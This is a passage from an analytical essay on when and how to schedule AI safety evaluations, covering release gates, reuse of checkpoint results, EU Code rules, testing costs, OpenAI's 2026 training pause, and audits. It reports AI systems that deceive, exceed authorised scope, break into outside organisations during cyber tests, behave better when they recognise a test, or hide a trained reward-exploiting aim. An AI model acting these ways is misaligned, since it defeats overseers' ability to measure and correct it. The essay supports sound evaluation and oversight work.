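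Passing the review once was not enough, because the problems appeared while the model was working on long tasks with real permissions. A two-hour test can't show what an agent does on its second day, so the developer should make its longest test at least as long as the work it will allow, and test again before letting the agent run for longer. It should also run the tests written in response to an incident before resuming use. The new tests might have prevented the pause if they had been part of the original review, but nobody could have written most of them before seeing the incidents. That is a good reason to start with a small group of staff and short tasks.

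The case also shows that an agent passes step-by-step grading when it combines permitted steps into a bad outcome, so a grader has to judge the whole sequence as well.

### Releasing the model

Before release, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety evaluations and tests its safeguards again with an automated attacker. Outside organisations test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts from internal deployment again to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews a Capabilities Report, which sets out whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which sets out whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model that has reached the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

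Internal use can provide evidence that a test can't. Suppose the hypothetical developer's staff run 20,000 agent sessions each working day and use the final version for three of the four weeks before release. Over those 300,000 sessions, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would appear about three times on average, with a 95% chance of appearing at least once. However, monitoring has to detect the behaviour when it occurs, and staff sessions may differ from those of customers.

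Besides the full assessment, the EU Code requires the developer to write a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. With this list written at release, the developer knows in advance which conditions are reasons to retest. If the EU's AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but must still submit an interim report with the justification on time.

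GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a model failing at this gate. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but in late September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal safety tests. The model had produced worse results on deception and on staying within its authorised scope.

The tests came early enough to protect customers, and OpenAI acted on them even though this meant sacrificing a planned product. But the decisive results came only weeks before the release date, presumably after most of the training was over. If the behaviour got worse gradually during reinforcement learning, charting the same tests across checkpoints could have revealed it much sooner, when there was less training to repeat. If it appeared only near the end, testing sooner would not have helped. The case also shows the risk of relying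 on version numbers, since a step from 6 to 6.1 sounds like a minor update and a developer might be tempted to reuse old alignment results for it.

### Results from an earlier version

If training continues during an evaluation, the developer will have replaced the tested version by the time evaluators finish. Nobody will use that version, so its results may not show what the newer one can do. For example, a report based only on AISI's tests of the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint would have missed the newer checkpoint's ability to finish the Cooling Tower range.

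Testing early leaves time for a thorough test, which can reveal more problems in a slightly older version of the model than a shallow test would in the final one. The outside evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have done much more with a nearly finished checkpoint a month earlier.

Results showing that a model has a dangerous capability generally apply to later checkpoints more reliably than results showing that it lacks one. If checkpoint 20 can already do something dangerous, the developer should assume that checkpoint 28 can too, and put the safeguards in place without waiting for another test. A low score applies to a later checkpoint only if it was so far below the threshold that the training since then could not have raised it to the threshold.

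Clean alignment results are harder to carry over to a later version of a model, because a model's behaviour can change even when its abilities don't. In OpenAI's study of o3, misaligned actions fell sharply on one task after further training but rose on another. Results on rare failures are even harder to carry over, because light fine-tuning can change those failures greatly while barely altering average behaviour, as Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment showed.

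A developer that wants to reuse alignment results has to run some of the same tests on both versions. Finding no significant difference proves little. With 500 trials on each version, a test would miss a rise from 1% to 2% about three times out of four. The developer should instead decide how large an increase it could accept, and test whether the data rule out anything larger. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. If both versions really fail at a rate *p*, the number of independent trials needed on each is

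*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *d* is the largest acceptable increase, for a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power. With *p* at 1% and *d* at one percentage point, *n* is about 1,220. Halving *d* to half a point raises it to about 4,900.

The Code contains two rules on reusing results. When assessing a new version of a model, Signatories don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. They can also argue that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model for a particular systemic risk, if they justify in the Model Report that the other model qualifies as a "safe reference model" and that the new one meets the criteria for comparison with it. Because each risk is compared separately, a model can qualify as similarly safe on biological weapons and still need the full process for cyberattacks.

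Reference models can drift in the same way as checkpoints. Suppose a developer compares each new model only with the previous one and accepts an increase in the failure rate of up to one percentage point each time. After five models, the failure rate could have risen by five points even though every model passed its comparison. The developer should instead compare each new model with the last one that had a full assessment of its own.

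The developer should also state the tested model version beside every result it publishes. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a reassuring result comes from the released model or a checkpoint from six weeks earlier. The Code calls for scores across model versions in the report to the AI Office.

### Keeping a released model in use

The justification for releasing a model can stop being true after release. Measure 7.6 of the Code lists grounds for updating the Model Report, and it is stricter about deliberate changes than about newly discovered problems. If the developer wants to change a model in a way that materially undermines the justification, it must finish a new full assessment before customers get the change. A developer that learns of a problem has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, but it should restrict the affected feature in the meantime if the risk may no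 longer be acceptable.

The following table shows which results each kind of change puts in doubt.

| Change | Tests to repeat | When |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or wider permissions | Agent tasks, alignment tests and rare-failure estimates with the tool | Before customers get it |
| Fine-tuning by customers | Refusals and misuse tests on fine-tuned copies | Before customers get it |
| More computation per answer | Capability tests at the new limit | Before the limit rises |
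| New classifier or filter | Attacks on the safeguards, and one request through every route | Before the switch |
| Incident or near miss | Tests built from what happened | As soon as they are ready |
| Better elicitation or test methods | Capability tests on which the model came near a threshold | Within a reasonable time |

Giving a model more computation per answer can take it past a capability threshold without any further training. This is easy to overlook because it can look like a pricing decision. Suppose a model scores 45% on a biology test with a threshold of 60%, and gains 4 percentage points each time its computation per answer doubles. If the developer then offers customers 16 times as much computation, which is four doublings, the score rises to 61%.

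Under the Code, an incident is a ground for an update even if it involves another company's "similar model", and so is a near miss. A break-in by one company's AI agents can therefore be a reason for a competitor to retest its own. A better evaluation method is also a ground for an update, because the old result may have been too low.

Signatories also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model after release, unless it is similarly safe or safer for the risk in question. This access covers the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, so evaluators can measure both what the product does and what someone might get out of it after defeating its safeguards.

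Every six months, signatories send the AI Office an update on their most capable models. This catches gradual changes that never seemed important enough to trigger a test. Signatories can skip the update for a model if its capabilities, tendencies and tools are unchanged, if a more capable model will replace it on the market in less than a month, or if it is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

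OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is looser on this point. Every six months, OpenAI will "determine whether to update" its report, and it won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code also counts changes in the model's tendencies and in what it has access to. If a model's test scores stayed the same but it gained access to customers' email, the Code would still require an update. Read literally, OpenAI's exception would allow the developer to skip it, although another clause in the framework calls for an update when new uses or integrations materially increase risk.

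OpenAI also says that it may run lighter-touch evaluations "from time to time", for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed. A developer writing its own schedule should require a fixed test at every update, because an update that unexpectedly changes the model's risks might otherwise go untested.

### The gates as a calendar

Suppose the invented developer starts pre-training on Monday 4 January 2027. Its model scores 45% on the cybersecurity test when reinforcement learning begins and gains 2 percentage points a week after that. The capability threshold is 60%, and the early-warning level is about 51%. Ordinary deep tests take a week, preparing stronger safeguards takes three weeks, and a full assessment takes 20 business days. Public holidays count as business days.

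| Date | Work or gate | Version tested | If the result is bad or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Jan, 17 Feb, 3 Apr 2027 | Lighter tests at 2x, 4x and 8x effective compute | That day's checkpoint | Run a deep test |
| 19–26 Apr | Gate for reinforcement learning: capability tests, containment tests and safety case | Checkpoint of 19 April | Reinforcement learning does not start |
| From 26 Apr | Screen at every checkpoint, with a deep test in the first week | Each new checkpoint | Run a deep test, and pause if containment is in doubt |
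| 20–27 May | Deep test after the early-warning level | Checkpoint 12 | Prepare cyber safeguards by 17 June |
| 13–20 June | Gate for internal use | Checkpoint 24 | Staff keep the previous model |
| 21–28 June | The same tests on the final version | Checkpoint 28 | Staff stay on checkpoint 24 if it is still acceptable |
| 7 June–16 July | Full assessment for release | Checkpoint 21 at first, then checkpoint 28 | Release moves to 16 August or later |
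| 19 July | Release | Checkpoint 28, with customers' tools and safeguards | |
| 6 Sept–1 Oct | Full assessment of a new browsing tool, due on 4 October | Released model with the tool | The tool does not launch |
| 19 Jan 2028 | Six-month report | Version then on sale | Restrict or withdraw the model |

The tests before reinforcement learning take a week, so the developer has to run them on a checkpoint from week 15 to avoid delaying reinforcement learning. That checkpoint has had about 94% of the final pre-training compute, and pre-training continues as before in the last week. The developer can reasonably use its results for the fully pre-trained model, provided none of them is close to a threshold.

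Checkpoint 12 is the first above the early-warning level. Its deep test finishes on 27 May, and the safeguards are ready on 17 June, about half a day before the model reaches the 60% threshold. If scores rose by 3 points a week instead of 2, the model would reach it nine days before the safeguards were ready, and the developer would have to pause the run.

Staff start using checkpoint 24 on 21 June, because the final version has not been tested by then. They switch to checkpoint 28 a week later if it passes, which leaves three weeks to observe it before release. The alternative is to delay internal use by a week.

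The full assessment can't rely entirely on an early checkpoint. Checkpoint 21 would score 57% on the cybersecurity test, below the threshold, while the final version scores 61%. The cybersecurity part therefore has to start again with checkpoint 28 on 21 June and ends on 16 July, the last working day before the planned release. In a risk area where checkpoint 21 scored 30%, the developer can use the longer assessment that began on 7 June and confirm it with a short comparison of the two versions.

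This schedule leaves no time to correct a problem found at the end. If the cybersecurity safeguards fail on 16 July, three weeks of repairs and a week of retesting would move the release to 16 August. The developer could announce that date from the start and release earlier if everything passes, so that a bad result wouldn't make it miss the announced date.

If the January report needs another full assessment, work on it has to begin by 22 December. If the developer sends the AI Office a complete updated report when the browsing tool launches on 4 October, the next six-month date moves to 4 April 2028.

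## Weighing evaluation against its cost and delay

If the invented developer's cybersecurity safeguards fail their test on 16 July, the release moves back by four weeks. Suppose each customer session earns 50 cents more on the new model than on the old one. At a million sessions a day, the delay costs $14 million, as much as running a $500,000 deep test at all 28 checkpoints. An extra deep test pays for itself if it has at least a one-in-28 chance of finding a fault in the safeguards early enough to prevent the delay.

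### What evaluations cost

Computation is the easiest cost to measure. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for tests of AI agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs to test nine models once on each of nine benchmarks. Running each test eight times would have cost about $320,000. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per evaluation, including grading. Running it once at each of the hypothetical developer's 28 checkpoints would cost about $266,000.

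The cost of running a test on one model is a poor guide to its cost on another. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports that a single task on one programming benchmark cost from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and the software around it. Those are the prices outsiders pay. A developer can run its own model for less, but it can't use the same processors for other work while the test runs.

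The cost of testing the best models is rising quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks. Reaching a fixed level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, but running the best model of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. The estimate of 3 to 18 times is very rough because it comes from only a handful of record-setting models per benchmark.

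AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a reason to expect the rise to continue. On cybersecurity and programming tasks, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly as the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. If task horizons double every four months, the longest tasks worth testing become eight times longer in a year and need about four to eight times as many tokens.

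Limiting the tokens a model can use in an evaluation saves money but can lead developers to underestimate its abilities. At the current frontier, AISI's estimate of the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. A developer that chose the lower limit would use up to 95% fewer tokens but underestimate that length by a factor of about seven.

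Developers need the same few experts for several tests at once, so expert time is a greater constraint than its hourly rate suggests. To measure human performance on RE-Bench, its test of AI research skills, METR had experts make 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, for a total of up to 568 hours before anyone tests a model. A developer can reuse such a human baseline, but it needs experts again for every red-teaming exercise and every alarm that requires investigation.

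New tests also stop being useful. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. If a test is useful for only a few months, it makes sense to budget for replacements every year.

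Idle hardware can cost more than all of these. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra's training run used more than 100,000 processors. At $2.50 an hour each, the rate that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumes for an Nvidia H100, 100,000 processors cost $6 million a day, or $42 million a week. OpenAI's processors and contracts will differ, but even at half that rate, an idle week would cost 42 times as much as one of the invented developer's deep tests.

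Developers can run most tests without pausing training by copying a checkpoint to other processors and testing it there. Training has to pause only if continuing without the result would be unsafe, for example because the next stage gives the model tools it might use to escape its environment.

### A best interval for repeated tests

Let *c* be the cost of one test and Δ the time between tests, in years. The developer runs 1/Δ tests a year and spends *c*/Δ on them. Suppose dangerous changes appear in the model at random, λ times a year, and that each does harm at a rate of *h* a year until a test finds it. A change is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, so it lasts Δ/2 on average. The total yearly cost is

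*c*/Δ + λ*h*Δ/2.

Testing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The slope of the total is −*c*/Δ² + λ*h*/2, and setting it to zero gives the cheapest interval:

Δ = √(2*c*/(λ*h*)).

With invented figures of $500,000 per test, two dangerous changes a year, and $50 million in harm for each year a change goes undetected, the interval between tests, Δ, is √(1/100), or 0.1 years (about five weeks). The developer then spends $5 million a year on tests and can expect $5 million a year in harm.

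If each test has an independent 50% chance of catching a dangerous change, a change gets past one test on average before another catches it. It then lasts an average of 1.5Δ instead of 0.5Δ. The best interval falls to √(*c*/(1.5λ*h*)), or about three weeks, and the total cost rises from $10 million to $17.3 million. A test that caught every change would lead to the same total cost at $1.5 million per run, three times the price of the weaker test. If a test always misses a change because its elicitation is weak, running it more often will not catch that change.

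The time needed to get a result and respond adds to the harm but does not change the best interval between evaluations. If the test takes one week and the response takes three, the two changes do another $7.7 million of harm a year. Preparing the response in advance, so that it takes no time, would prevent $5.8 million of that.

The table applies the formula to different kinds of test, on the assumption that each catches every change. The cheap screen's cost of $30,000 includes the expected cost of false alarms, since one screen in twenty gives a false alarm that leads to a $500,000 deep test. Tests that stop training are assumed to halt 100,000 processors for a week.

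| Test | Cost each time | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap screen | $30,000 | 9 days |
| Deep test beside training | $500,000 | 5 weeks |
| Deep test that halts training, with 80% of the processors given other work | $8.9 million | 22 weeks |
| Deep test that halts training, with every processor idle | $42.5 million | 48 weeks |

Reinforcement learning takes only eight weeks in the hypothetical example. On these figures, the developer should run evaluations while training continues throughout that stage, and pause training only at a gate or after a serious alarm.

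### When the formula misleads

Moderate errors in the formula's inputs raise the total cost only slightly. A fourfold error in λ*h* makes the interval twice or half its ideal length, which raises the total cost by 25%. But if the harm is 100 times what the developer assumed, the interval is ten times too long and the total cost is about five times the achievable minimum.

Errors that large are easy to make, because nobody has good figures for λ or *h*. If a developer found no dangerous changes in a year of perfect testing, the true rate could still be as high as three a year, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. With imperfect tests, the limit is higher. The rate also varies, since dangerous changes are more likely during reinforcement learning than in a month when nobody modifies the model. The harm rate jumps when a model leaves its isolated environment or goes on sale, so calculating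 an interval for each stage is better than calculating one for the whole year.

The formula is inadequate for irreversible harm, even with a more accurate estimate of *h*. It gives the same five weeks whether a dangerous change causes $50 million of ordinary losses a year or carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $50 billion disaster. A large company could absorb the ordinary losses, but finding the fault at the next test would not undo the disaster. Some harms, such as deaths in an engineered epidemic, have no sensible price. A developer facing such a risk needs the test result before it gives the model the access that would make the harm possible, even if the formula suggests testing later.

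### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of safety work that stopped training. In August 2026, it disclosed that it had paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. During that time, it hardened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

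OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Leaving 100,000 processors idle for two weeks, at $2.50 an hour each, would have cost $84 million. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, so the actual loss of computing time may have been much smaller. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so the pause delayed that work less than the rest.

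The delay to Astra's release is harder to estimate. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and released it on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the planned release date had been unclear, so outsiders can't tell how much of those four weeks was delay.

Much of the work during the pause was building safeguards rather than running tests. The episode is therefore better evidence of the delay caused by discovering late that safeguards are inadequate than of the delay caused by evaluations. Some of the engineering would have been necessary anyway, but OpenAI could have done more of it while training continued.

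The new monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the compute used for monitored inference (running the models), although the figure varies considerably between workloads. If the invented developer spent $100 million on monitored inference, monitoring would add about $20 million, compared with about $2.3 million for a cheap screen at every checkpoint and three deep tests. Monitoring costs grow with how much the model is used, while test costs grow with the number of checkpoints. Tests and monitoring are also used to detect different problems, so tests can't replace monitoring just because they cost less.

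### The dispute over delay

Competition gives developers a reason to shorten their tests. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut some testers' time from months to days as it hurried to release new models. A few days can be reasonable if testers have prepared and automated their work, but it leaves little time to follow up anything unexpected.

Anthropic made a more principled argument based on competition when, in February 2026, it withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It argued, in remarks quoted by Axios, that a developer that pauses alone to put safety measures in place may lose its lead to less careful companies without making anyone safer.

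This is a serious objection to a long halt by a single company. It is a weak objection to tests that run alongside training, because they give competitors no extra time. The August pause suggests that short halts are tolerable too, since OpenAI still released Astra within weeks. But that is only one case, and OpenAI was among the leaders when it paused.

The argument also supports rules that apply to all developers. A developer pays for its own tests and delays, but other people bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. If the hypothetical developer counts only a tenth of that harm, the formula gives a testing interval of 16 weeks instead of five, and the total cost to everyone rises from $10 million to about $17 million a year. Requiring all developers to test more often would correct this, and none would fall behind the others by complying.

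Developers and their lobbyists fought over such a requirement during the drafting of the EU Code. According to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, the first draft called for developers to reassess their safety frameworks every year, and the second called for them to do so every six months. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that six-monthly reports were "not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents. It proposed updates only after major shifts in a model's risk. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper in the register, complained that the reports would keep essential staff away from core business.

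Brundage gave the most concrete reply on cost in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Brundage estimated that a large company that already managed its risks reasonably would need at most one extra programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply with most of the rules for the riskiest models. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, these three employees would cost as much as three of the hypothetical developer's deep tests. The estimate covered the whole set of rules and did not address the six-month interval separately.

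Brundage agreed with the critics on some points. The draft set a target for engineering hours spent on eliciting models' abilities, at 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest non-safety project. Brundage thought this could force companies nearly to double their engineering staff, and recommended dropping it. Inefficient paperwork could also hurt safety's reputation inside companies, so Brundage suggested reducing it. Regulators could accept existing system cards, with supplements where needed, and replace some of the documentation with visits by outside assessors, who would work inside a company for a week every few months.

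The critics were right that a report repeating the last one makes nobody safer. But updating only after a major shift depends on the developer noticing the shift, and a slow rise in a failure rate may go unnoticed until somebody tests for it. The final Code, which combines updates after material changes with a six-month limit, is a reasonable compromise for reporting. For the invented developer, two deep tests a year would cost only $1 million, while the expected harm between tests would be $25 million. On those figures, six months is too long to wait between tests, even if it is the right interval for reports.

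Outside testing was also disputed. Boniface de Champris of the technology lobby group CCIA told Euronews (2025) that the third draft still contained "burdensome external risk assessments". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper, argued that there were few expert assessors and no established standard for judging them. CSIS reports that organisations concerned with long-term risks wanted outside assessment to be mandatory, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed. A shortage of assessors is a better reason to book them early and train more of them than to let every developer check only its own work.

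### Ways to save time

Preparing for evaluations before the training run saves the most time because it delays nothing. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers model the risks, set the thresholds and predict the necessary safeguards before the final run begins. That leaves only the measurements and an open-ended search for unexpected risks to do during training and before release. They add that developers are under less commercial pressure when they do this work long before a release date.

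*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* objected to a related rule in the draft that would have required developers to submit forecasts and assessment plans four weeks after notifying regulators of a model. It argued that information from before the end of training would be incomplete and misleading. This is a fair objection to treating a forecast as a finding, but not to using one to prepare. A wrong forecast can still lead a developer to build the right test environment, and the developer can correct the forecast when the results arrive.

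Automation saves staff time, and researchers are also finding ways to run fewer or shorter tests. Ndzomga kept only tasks that earlier attempts had solved 30% to 70% of the time, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Results on the smaller set still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even when the agents used unfamiliar supporting software. But they were much less useful for predicting those agents' scores, explaining 65% of the variation instead of 90%.

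That makes the smaller set useful for comparing checkpoints but unsuitable for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It also leaves out the tasks that earlier models almost never solved, which may be the ones that define the threshold. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) similarly warns that a partial test can save money while covering the wrong groups of tasks.

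*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money within each run by predicting the outcome and stopping once confidence in the prediction is high enough. On three agent benchmarks, it cut steps and tokens substantially while largely preserving each agent's success rate. Stopping early makes sense for routine capability tests, but in an alignment evaluation it could miss misconduct that occurs after success or failure becomes predictable.

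A developer can also reduce the cost of elicitation by trying many prompts and tools briefly, then testing only the best ones fully. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) tested this kind of elimination for choosing programming agents. On one benchmark, the method met its target for a good choice at 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent fully. The developer still has to run the complete final test on the chosen setup, because picking the best setup takes less evidence than measuring how capable it is.

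Sharing tests and results avoids paying for the same work twice. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark because earlier results were published only as a single score. Publishing the full records in a common format would let later groups spend their money on new questions. Developers can't publish dangerous-capability tests as freely, since the tasks could help attackers or end up in training data, but they can share them privately with evaluators and other developers. Brundage recommends pooling other safety work, such as security research.

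A developer can save weeks by reusing its own evaluation results while they are still valid. If it records the exact model version, tools, settings and token limit for every test, it can quickly see which results a change has made obsolete and repeat only those tests. Without these records, it must either repeat every test or rely on results that may no longer apply.

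## Checking whether a schedule works

A developer can check whether it kept to its testing schedule by recording the date, model version and settings of every test. But tests run on time can still miss faults because they are too easy, or because the model has learned to pass or recognise them.

### Late tests and missing tests

When Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024, it reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It judged that this and some other procedural lapses had posed minimal risk, which is plausible. If scores rise by 2 points a week, as in the invented case, a three-day delay uses up less than one point of the margin below a capability threshold.

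Anthropic could count the days because its policy set a fixed interval at the time. If a policy ties evaluations to events instead, the log also has to record when each trigger condition was met.

If nobody scheduled a test, a log can't show that it was late. The sign that it was late is an incident before the first relevant test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. The order of events supports this argument.

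Checks can also miss part of what they are supposed to cover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. The search found three break-ins at other organisations but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

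Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the only serious incidents Claude found were the same four. Finding all four again tests the search, but only on a small sample. The true detection rate could be as low as 47%, because a search with that rate would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from one partner's misconfigured tests, so they provide little evidence about how well the search finds other kinds of incident.

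### Tests that have become too easy

A test separates two models best when they pass about half of its tasks. In the Rasch model, a standard way of analysing exam results, the information a task provides about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of passing. This is 0.25 at a 50% chance and 0.029 at 97%, so a developer needs almost nine times as many of the easier tasks to measure ability equally well. A test is called saturated when models pass nearly all of its tasks.

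METR said in May 2026 that it can't reliably measure task horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. The earlier example, with a 40-hour threshold and a test every three months, had an early-warning level of 20 hours. A developer relying on METR's tasks couldn't tell whether a model had reached that level. It would have to build longer tasks or act once a model reached 16 hours.

When tests saturate, developers tend to fall back on weaker evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations had saturated by its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to decide whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Even if all 16 members of a random sample give the same answer, up to 17% of the staff could disagree.

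METR (2026) found further faults in the survey when it reviewed the report in May. The answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The August report had the same problem. According to ai.rud.is, the best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, and Anthropic kept its "low" rating with less conviction.

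A developer can anticipate saturation by plotting the share of tasks that each new model always passes. Once that share reaches about half, the developer should start writing harder tasks, because the next model may arrive before they are built and checked.

### Tests that the model has learned to pass

Developers turn known failures into tests and use them to judge repairs. OpenAI does this with the findings of its auditing agents. This is sensible, but each time a developer keeps a repair because it improved the score, the score becomes less informative about how the model behaves in other situations. The model may have learned to handle the tested scenarios while the underlying fault remains. This can happen even if the scenarios never enter the training data, because the developer still uses the test results to choose between versions of the model.

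The remedy is to keep some scenarios out of development. Suppose the invented developer writes 200 scenarios, splits them randomly in half, and shows the training team results for only one half. The final model fails 1 of the 100 visible scenarios and 9 of the 100 held-back ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction only about 2% of the time, so the model has probably adapted to the visible half. The developer should use the 9% figure at the gate. It then needs new held-back scenarios for the next round, because fixing the nine failures makes the old ones part of development.

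### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Later figures from Anthropic support this concern. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and scored each transcript for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The score was 6 or higher out of 10 in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

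cheema's complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That omission matters more than the exact percentage, since the model might have made equally safe choices without recognising the test.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better, since the models in OpenAI's study heeded warnings more often in real use than in tests. The experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that believes it is being graded on finishing the task might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by always adjusting test results in the same direction.

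Testing more often doesn't correct for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, because every test shares the bias. The same is true of under-elicitation. Suppose a model would fail 2% of the time in real use, but recognises the test and behaves well in 80% of the cases it would otherwise fail. The measured rate is then 0.4%. A test of 1,000 trials with four failures gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 1%. Pooling 1,000 trials from each of 28 similar checkpoints narrows the interval to about 0.33% to 0.48%, which makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Neither interval includes the true rate of 2%.

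A shared bias can also reverse the measured trend. A model's awareness that it is being tested can rise during a single training run, as o3's did. Suppose the true failure rate doubles from 1% to 2% during reinforcement learning, while the share of failures hidden because the model recognizes the test rises from 50% to 80%. The measured rate then falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, so the developer sees a slight improvement even though the model fails twice as often.

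A developer can check one evaluation method against another that has a different weakness. For example, it can run the same kind of task in an artificial setting and as a replay of real work, then compare the failure rates. Distinguishing a 0.4% failure rate from a 2% rate with 80% power takes about 720 independent trials in each setting. If the rates differ by a factor of five, the developer can allow for that in later tests of the same model, but it has to repeat the comparison for each new model. The model may also recognize replays as tests, so live observation during internal use is a useful third check.

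METR (2026) raised a related objection in its review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, meaning its chance of detecting a problem that exists. Evaluation awareness may reduce this sensitivity. Anthropic could best answer the objection by measuring the sensitivity directly.

### Planting a known fault

To measure a schedule's sensitivity to a kind of fault, someone outside the evaluation team trains copies of some checkpoints to have that fault, such as deleting files without permission in a small share of tasks, and puts them in the queue in place of the real checkpoints. The evaluators run their usual tests without knowing which checkpoints were replaced. The schedule's sensitivity to that kind of fault is the share of faulty copies that trigger an alarm.

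The queue also needs clean copies, because evaluators who flag everything would have perfect sensitivity. Suppose the hypothetical developer runs its $5,000 screen on 20 faulty copies and 20 clean ones, and the screen flags 14 of the faulty copies and one clean copy. Its sensitivity is 70% (exact 95% confidence interval 46% to 88%), and its false-alarm rate is 5% (about 0.1% to 25%). The 40 screens cost $200,000 in total, less than one deep test, although making the copies costs extra.

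These figures show how far to trust a clean result. If the developer thought beforehand that a checkpoint had a 10% chance of containing such a fault, a clean screen lowers that chance to

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95),

or about 3.4%. If the true sensitivity is only 46%, the chance is about 6%. To show that the screen catches at least 90% of such faults, the developer would need to plant 29 and miss none of them.

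Planting a fault can also test the schedule's timing. The developer adds the same fault to every copy made after a randomly chosen checkpoint, then records how many days pass before the first alarm and how many more before someone decides what to do. One senior person must know about the exercise so that a planted alarm doesn't stop the real run. The faulty copies must stay inside the test environment, and the developer should delete them afterwards.

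In 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of getting high scores from the reward model (the program that scores answers during training), even where those scores were mistaken. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors in the reward model's scoring, including higher scores for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these errors and to avoid revealing its aim.

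Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with a model. The three that could examine its parameters and training data discovered the model's aim. The fourth could only send queries and read the answers, and it failed.

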